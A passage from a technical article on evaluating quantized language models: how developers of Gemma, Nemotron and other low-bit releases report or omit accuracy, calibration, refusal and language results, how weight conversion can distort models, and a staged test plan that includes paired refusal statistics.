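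The repair that Thomas proposes offers some evidence of how much the language mix matters. It freezes the 3-bit model and trains a small add-on for each language with the ordinary task loss, so it resembles QLoRA more than full QAT. On Qwen2.5-3B, the Arabic add-on recovered 79% of the perplexity loss in Arabic, while a single add-on trained on four languages recovered 70%. For French, the shared add-on did better (54% compared with 38%). Across eight languages, the separate add-ons recovered 64% of the perplexity loss but only 28% of the lost exam accuracy. Some of the perplexity improvement may have come from learning the style of the web texts, since the training and test samples came from the same kind of collection.

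The only QAT results by social group come from the skin classifiers, which weren't trained with ordinary QAT. Woergaard and Selvan give more bits to the parts of the network that matter most to any one group, and they penalize the difference between the highest and lowest group losses. In the classifier described at the start, this reduced the accuracy gap from 5.7 points after plain 4-bit rounding to 2.4, still above the original 0.8. When they trained the same type of network on photographs labelled by skin type, the method raised accuracy from 45.5% to 54.1%, slightly above the original's 53.0%. The gap between skin types was 12.3 points, about the same as the original's 12.1. They didn't test QAT without the fairness measures, so we can't tell from these results whether ordinary QAT would narrow or widen such gaps.

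## What do evaluations of quantized models leave out?

Developers who release low-bit models mostly publish accuracy scores, and some publish no scores for the low-bit version. They rarely report its calibration, its refusals or its performance in particular languages. Adding those tests would help, but a developer may still compare the model with the wrong baseline, convert it badly after training, or run the safety tests at one precision and release the model at another.

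### What developers publish

When Google released its QAT versions of Gemma 3 in April 2025, the announcement gave one measure of their quality: QAT cut the rise in perplexity from rounding by 54%. Readers can't tell from this how large the rise was. If plain rounding raised perplexity from 8.00 to 8.50, the QAT version would reach 8.23. If plain rounding raised it from 8.00 to 12.00, the QAT version would reach 9.84, making it a much worse model despite the same 54% reduction.

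Google's announcement of its Gemma 3 QAT models includes a chart of human preference ratings, but Google used 16-bit versions of every model in it to make the comparison fair. As the news site The Decoder noted, Google released no new benchmark results to support its claim that the QAT models were robust to quantization. The card for the largest one, *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, lists dozens of benchmark scores, but they are for the pre-trained base models, which Google had neither quantized nor trained to hold conversations. When Google announced Gemma 4 QAT in June 2026, it claimed higher overall quality than standard PTQ but again gave no scores.

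NVIDIA published much more about Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion weights released in August 2026. NVIDIA's card for the 4-bit version (2026) lists scores on 14 benchmarks next to those of the 16-bit original. HivenetQuant, an account the cloud company Hivenet uses to publish quantized models, made the same kind of comparison on nine benchmarks for a PTQ version of Gemma 4. HivenetQuant's *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it-NVFP4* reports that both versions received identical prompts and settings.

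| | Gemma 3 QAT | Gemma 4 QAT (announcement) | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Gemma 4 from HivenetQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the low-bit version | no scores | no scores | 14 benchmarks | 9 benchmarks |
| Fidelity to the original | no | no | no | no |
| Calibration | no | no | no | no |
| Refusals of harmful requests | general statement | no | tests named, no scores | no |
| Refusals of harmless requests | no | no | no | no |
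| Social bias | general statement | no | test named, no score | no |
| Languages other than English | base models only | no | no | no |
| Precision used in safety tests | not stated | no tests reported | not stated | no tests reported |

Red Hat's 4-bit version of the same Gemma 4 model has a similar card, which FriendliAI reproduces. Red Hat tested the model on eight benchmarks, all of which measure ability. It ran each one at least three times with different random seeds, which helps separate the effect of rounding from chance.

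These documents sometimes draw stronger conclusions than their scores support. HivenetQuant writes that the 4-bit model matches the original "within noise on every dimension tested", but its accuracy fell by 5.4 points on questions about diagrams and by 3.6 points on calling software tools. HivenetQuant also claims that the model's understanding of images is "fully retained" because the vision encoder stayed at 16 bits. The drop on diagrams counts against this, since the rest of the model also has to interpret the encoder's output.

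In a blog post of 17 August 2026 on how it made the 4-bit Nemotron, *Developing Nemotron 3.5 Lightning NVFP4 with QAD Using NVIDIA Model Optimizer*, NVIDIA writes that quantization-aware distillation (QAD) consistently beats PTQ on agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step work with tools. On the final model, QAD scored higher on five of the seven agentic and coding benchmarks and on eight of all 16. The typical benchmark score was 99.24% of the original model's with PTQ and 98.97% with QAD. QAD helped more on two earlier versions that NVIDIA had rounded more coarsely, raising this figure from about 96% to between 98.5% and 99.7%.

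Claims of equal quality are common. Fayyaz (2026), for instance, promises "half the size" and the "same accuracy" in the title of a September guide, *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization*. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None of the sources had stated in advance how small a difference would count as equivalent or released the answers to individual questions behind the claim. Five gave too little information to check the claim numerically. Singh calls the claims unsupported by the evidence that came with them, but doesn't call any of them false.

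### Choosing the baseline

A developer can compare a 4-bit QAT model with the original 16-bit model or with the QAT model before the final rounding of its weights. The first comparison shows what changes for a user who switches from the original. The second shows the effect of that rounding but leaves out everything that changed during QAT.

The choice can turn a gain into a loss. These perplexities for Gemma 3 come from a forum user whose tests appear in Hardware Corner's *Smarter Local LLMs, Lower VRAM Costs*:

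| Version of Gemma 3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 8.43 |
| QAT weights before rounding | 8.20 |
| QAT weights in Q4_0 | 8.25 |

The 4-bit model's perplexity is 2.1% lower than the original's but 0.6% higher than that of its own unrounded weights. The test can't independently support Google's 54% figure, as Hardware Corner believes it does, because the user didn't test a plainly rounded version and there was no increase over the original's perplexity to reduce. The result does suggest that QAT changed the model in addition to reducing the error from rounding, since an exact copy would have had the original's perplexity. A measure such as KL divergence would be needed to show how much the model changed.

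Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, used the unrounded QAT weights as the baseline when it measured its conversions of Gemma 4. In Unsloth's *Gemma 4 QAT*, the smallest model chose the same top token as this baseline at 98.2% of positions. In a forum discussion of Google's release, one reader misread Unsloth's results as nearly 100% of the original model's accuracy, and another pointed out that the baseline was the QAT weights, not the original model.

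We can learn almost nothing from the 1.8% figure alone about how often the converted file's top token differs from the original model's. If the unrounded QAT weights produced a different top token from the original model at 10% of positions, and the converted file differed from those weights at 1.8%, the converted file would differ from the original at between 8.2% and 11.8% of positions.

Even the right baseline's score can vary between tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repair tasks, the original Nemotron scored 39.33 on the model card and 37.13 in the blog post. This 2.2-point gap is about twice QAD's 1.07-point lead over PTQ on the same benchmark.

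The original model may also be a poor target if it has a fault the developer wants to fix. NVIDIA measured how often an earlier version of Nemotron declined to guess when it couldn't answer a factual question correctly. The original scored 62.2, the PTQ version 69.0 and the QAD version 64.7. NVIDIA therefore recorded QAD as 4.35 points worse than PTQ, although QAD was much closer to the original. On this test, PTQ suits a developer who wants fewer wrong guesses, while QAD suits one who needs a faithful copy.

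### Conversion and serving

After QAT, a converter has to write the weights in a format that users' software can read. If it chooses its scales differently from the training software, it rounds the weights a second time. Suppose training leaves four weights at 0.91, −0.39, 0.13 and 0, on a grid with steps of 0.13. A converter that divides the largest weight by 8 uses steps of about 0.114 instead. It keeps 0.91 and 0 but changes −0.39 to −0.34 and 0.13 to 0.11, which adds rounding errors that the model wasn't trained to handle.

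According to Unsloth, this happened with Gemma 4. When Unsloth converted the QAT weights to Q4_0 with llama.cpp's standard procedure, only 24.77% of the bytes matched the QAT weights. Unsloth attributes this to llama.cpp storing scales in a different 16-bit format from the one in Google's weights, and to its rule for choosing scales, which isn't the best one for these models. With its own rule, Unsloth raised the match to 99.96%. The table shows how far each conversion moved the model from the unrounded QAT weights.

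| Gemma 4 model | KL divergence, standard conversion | KL divergence, Unsloth's | Changed top tokens, standard | Changed top tokens, Unsloth's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0.051 | 0.002 | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| E4B | 0.038 | 0.001 | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 12B | 0.507 | 0.133 | 25.9% | 11.2% |
| 26B | 0.361 | 0.098 | 29.8% | 14.4% |
| 31B | 0.093 | 0.014 | 12.1% | 3.3% |

These changes are large for a step that should nearly copy the original model. When Counathe and colleagues rounded a 9-billion-weight Qwen model to NVFP4 with GPTQ, only 5.5% of top tokens changed.

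Google doesn't mention a conversion problem in its announcement, and it calls the weights "unquantized checkpoints" that users can convert to formats supporting Q4_0. But a 99.96% match would be possible only if nearly all of the weights already lay on a 4-bit grid. That would also explain why Unsloth found that files with more bits were less accurate, since a finer grid with different steps can miss the exact values reached in training. However, Unsloth doesn't name the model behind the 99.96% figure, and its best 12B file still changes 11% of top tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect copy.

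Google also offers files already converted for llama.cpp. Unsloth's table has no separate row for them, so it doesn't show whether they have the fault. Unsloth also publishes competing files, so it has an interest in the answer. Anyone with the weights could settle the question by comparing Google's converted files with the unrounded weights, block by block. Other conversions carry similar risks. According to a model card reproduced by FriendliAI, users of another version of the 26B QAT model should expect some degradation and use an NVIDIA version where accuracy is critical.

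A conversion can also follow its recipe exactly and still produce a useless file. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Six of them solved none of 164 programming tasks, and a seventh solved at most six. All seven ran at normal speed and produced text, so a user would have had to read the output to notice the problem. They were all 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights.

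Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every rebuilt file matched Ollama's exactly. The files were therefore intact, and the models failed because they were rounded so coarsely without calibration data. When Patodiya used calibration data to choose the scales for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, its score rose from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four failing levels. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B worked without calibration data, so the recipe alone doesn't predict which files will fail. In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya had compared the broken files with another distributor's, made by a different recipe, and wrongly concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective.

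Comparing each file with a 16-bit version from the same library doesn't catch failures that the 16-bit version shares. All 12 files of one small DeepSeek coding model did badly, including the 16-bit one, which solved 16 of the 164 tasks (about 10%). DeepSeek had reported 65.2% on an easier version of the benchmark, using its own prompt. Patodiya suspects the cause is an omission in the files that affects how text is split into tokens, but couldn't confirm it because other models with the same omission worked.

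Scoring software can affect a model's score more than rounding does. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a 16-bit model's replies, and its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Patodiya's scorer at first marked one task as failed for every file because the task's tests ran too slowly when many ran at once. A developer who scores the original and quantized models with different software could easily mistake such an error for an effect of quantization.

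### Testing one precision and deploying another

NVIDIA names two prompt collections it used to test Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for unsafe content, and it names BBQ as its test of social bias, but it gives no scores for either. The model card for the 16-bit version has the same text on safety and bias, so a reader can't tell whether NVIDIA tested the 4-bit model, the 16-bit model or both. NVIDIA tested for bias only in English, although the model also supports Spanish, French, German, Italian and Japanese.

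The precision matters because most users won't run the 16-bit version. NVIDIA intends it mainly for customization and further training, and vLLM's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16* treats the 4-bit version as the default for deployment. NVIDIA also warns that training the model to follow instructions makes it more vulnerable to jailbreaks and to malicious instructions hidden in documents. Without scores at both precisions, users can't tell whether rounding to 4 bits increases or reduces this vulnerability.

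It isn't clear whether NVIDIA made the 4-bit file with QAD or PTQ, so a researcher who used it as an example of QAD could be studying PTQ. The blog post presents the released model as a product of QAD. The model card, dated six days earlier, lists PTQ as the last stage and doesn't mention distillation. Most of the card's scores are closer to the blog post's PTQ results than to its QAD results, but the original model's scores also differ between the two documents, so the comparison is inconclusive. NVIDIA may have replaced the file after writing the card.

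Releasing a model only in low precision avoids part of this problem. With OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, tests on the released 4-bit model apply to the weights that users download. But results can also depend on the precision of the activations and the key-value cache. NVIDIA notes that gpt-oss has 4-bit weights only, whereas the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano has 4-bit activations as well. A company that ran gpt-oss with 4-bit activations to gain speed would need new tests. HivenetQuant ran all its benchmarks with an 8-bit key-value cache, and its results may not hold for a user who chooses a 4-bit one.

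### Pairing the results

Suppose a developer sends the same 200 harmful prompts to a model before and after quantization. The original model refuses 190 of them, and the quantized model refuses 180.

| | Refuses after | Complies after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before | 176 | 14 | 190 |
| Complied before | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

If we treat the 95% and 90% refusal rates as coming from separate samples, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.06. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if quantization had no effect. The usual cutoff is 0.05, so the developer would report no significant change.

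But the two versions answered the same prompts, and the 182 prompts with the same result both times don't show which way quantization pushes the model. Only the other 18 do. If quantization were equally likely to add or remove a refusal, each of these would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is

p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.03

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in 18 tosses, and the 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the test to detect losses of accuracy.

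The paired test doesn't always give a smaller p-value. If the model had lost 20 refusals and gained 10, the two rates would still be 95% and 90%, but p would be about 0.10. If it had lost 10 and gained none, p would be 0.002. The rates are the same in all three cases, so a developer who publishes only the rates leaves out the information needed to distinguish them.

A result above 0.05 doesn't show that the models are equivalent, because the test may simply have been too small. To support a claim of equivalence, a developer should first choose a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and then test whether the difference is smaller than that. Singh estimates the number of prompts this takes as

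n = 6.18 × d / m²

where d is the share of prompts on which the two versions' results differ, m is the margin, and 6.18 gives a four-in-five chance of success if the true difference is zero. In the example, d is 18 / 200, or 0.09. Showing that the refusal rate has moved by less than 5 points would take about 220 prompts, and by less than 2 points about 1,390. If the true difference isn't zero, it would take more.

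The same formula shows that many accuracy claims are weak. On MMLU, a typical compressed model has a flip rate of 14%, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions and a margin of 1 point 8,656. Singh also compared GPTQ and AWQ versions of the same models in eight settings. In five of them, a different calibration sample from the same source was enough to change which method scored higher.

### A short test plan

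The developer should test the exact file that users will download, in the software and with the settings they will use. The developer should also run the original model in the same software wherever possible. The tests below start with those that take the least effort, so a broken model fails before anyone runs the more demanding ones.

| Order | What to measure | Prompts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
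| 1 | Whether the model works at all | 15 easy tasks that the original solves | about half a minute |
| 2 | Ordinary variation between runs | the prompts for steps 4 and 5, sent to the original twice | one extra run |
| 3 | KL divergence and changed top tokens | ordinary text and the original's own replies, in each supported language | reading text, without generating any |
| 4 | Accuracy, flips and calibration | the benchmarks the developer already uses | saving each answer and its probability |
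| 5 | Refusals in both directions | at least 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound dangerous | generating and judging replies |
| 6 | Differences between groups and languages | bias tests, and the prompts from step 5 in translation | more prompts and careful translation |
| 7 | Long answers and work with tools | tasks like those in the intended use | long runs and human review |

The main baseline at every step is the original 16-bit model. Comparing the QAT model with a version rounded to the same format without extra training shows whether QAT was worth the effort. If the QAT model differs unexpectedly from the original, the developer should also test the weights from before conversion, simulating the rounding as in training. If those weights behave well, the conversion caused the problem. The developer would need the larger five-version experiment to find out whether the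 rounding or the extra training changed the model's refusals.

Step 3 should include the original model's replies to harmful requests, since an average over ordinary text could hide a large change in them. It should report the first few tokens separately, because a refusal usually begins there. In step 5, a reviewer should read every reply whose label changed, which in the example above means 18 pairs of replies instead of 200. Incoherent replies should have their own category.

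Steps 6 and 7 may use up the money that quantization was meant to save, but most of the earlier steps cost very little. Patodiya's 15-task test took about 30 seconds per file, and a second check of 66 files that passed found none broken. Step 4 uses benchmark runs that developers already pay for. A step 3 test on a million tokens would involve no training and use about 0.2% as much text as NVIDIA's recipe for distilling Nemotron, which trains on about 419 million tokens.

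The refusal test also takes little time. On a set of consumer graphics cards, HivenetQuant's two versions of Gemma 4 each wrote about 200 tokens per second when handling one request at a time. At that speed, each version would take about 17 minutes to write 400 replies of 500 tokens, and less if it handled several requests at once. Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. If the result changes on 9% of them, about 280 harmful prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the refusal rate. Comparing rates of 15% and 20% in separate samples takes about 900 prompts per version for the same chance.

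Developers who want to spend even less could screen many versions with Kadadekar's index, which is based on the wording of a model's refusals. Kadadekar warns against using it as proof of safety and sends every suspicious version on to direct tests. A small publisher could reasonably stop after step 5 and list the languages and uses it hasn't tested. A company that offers the model for medical advice or in a dozen languages should complete the plan, because the damage may appear only in cases that the cheap tests leave out.
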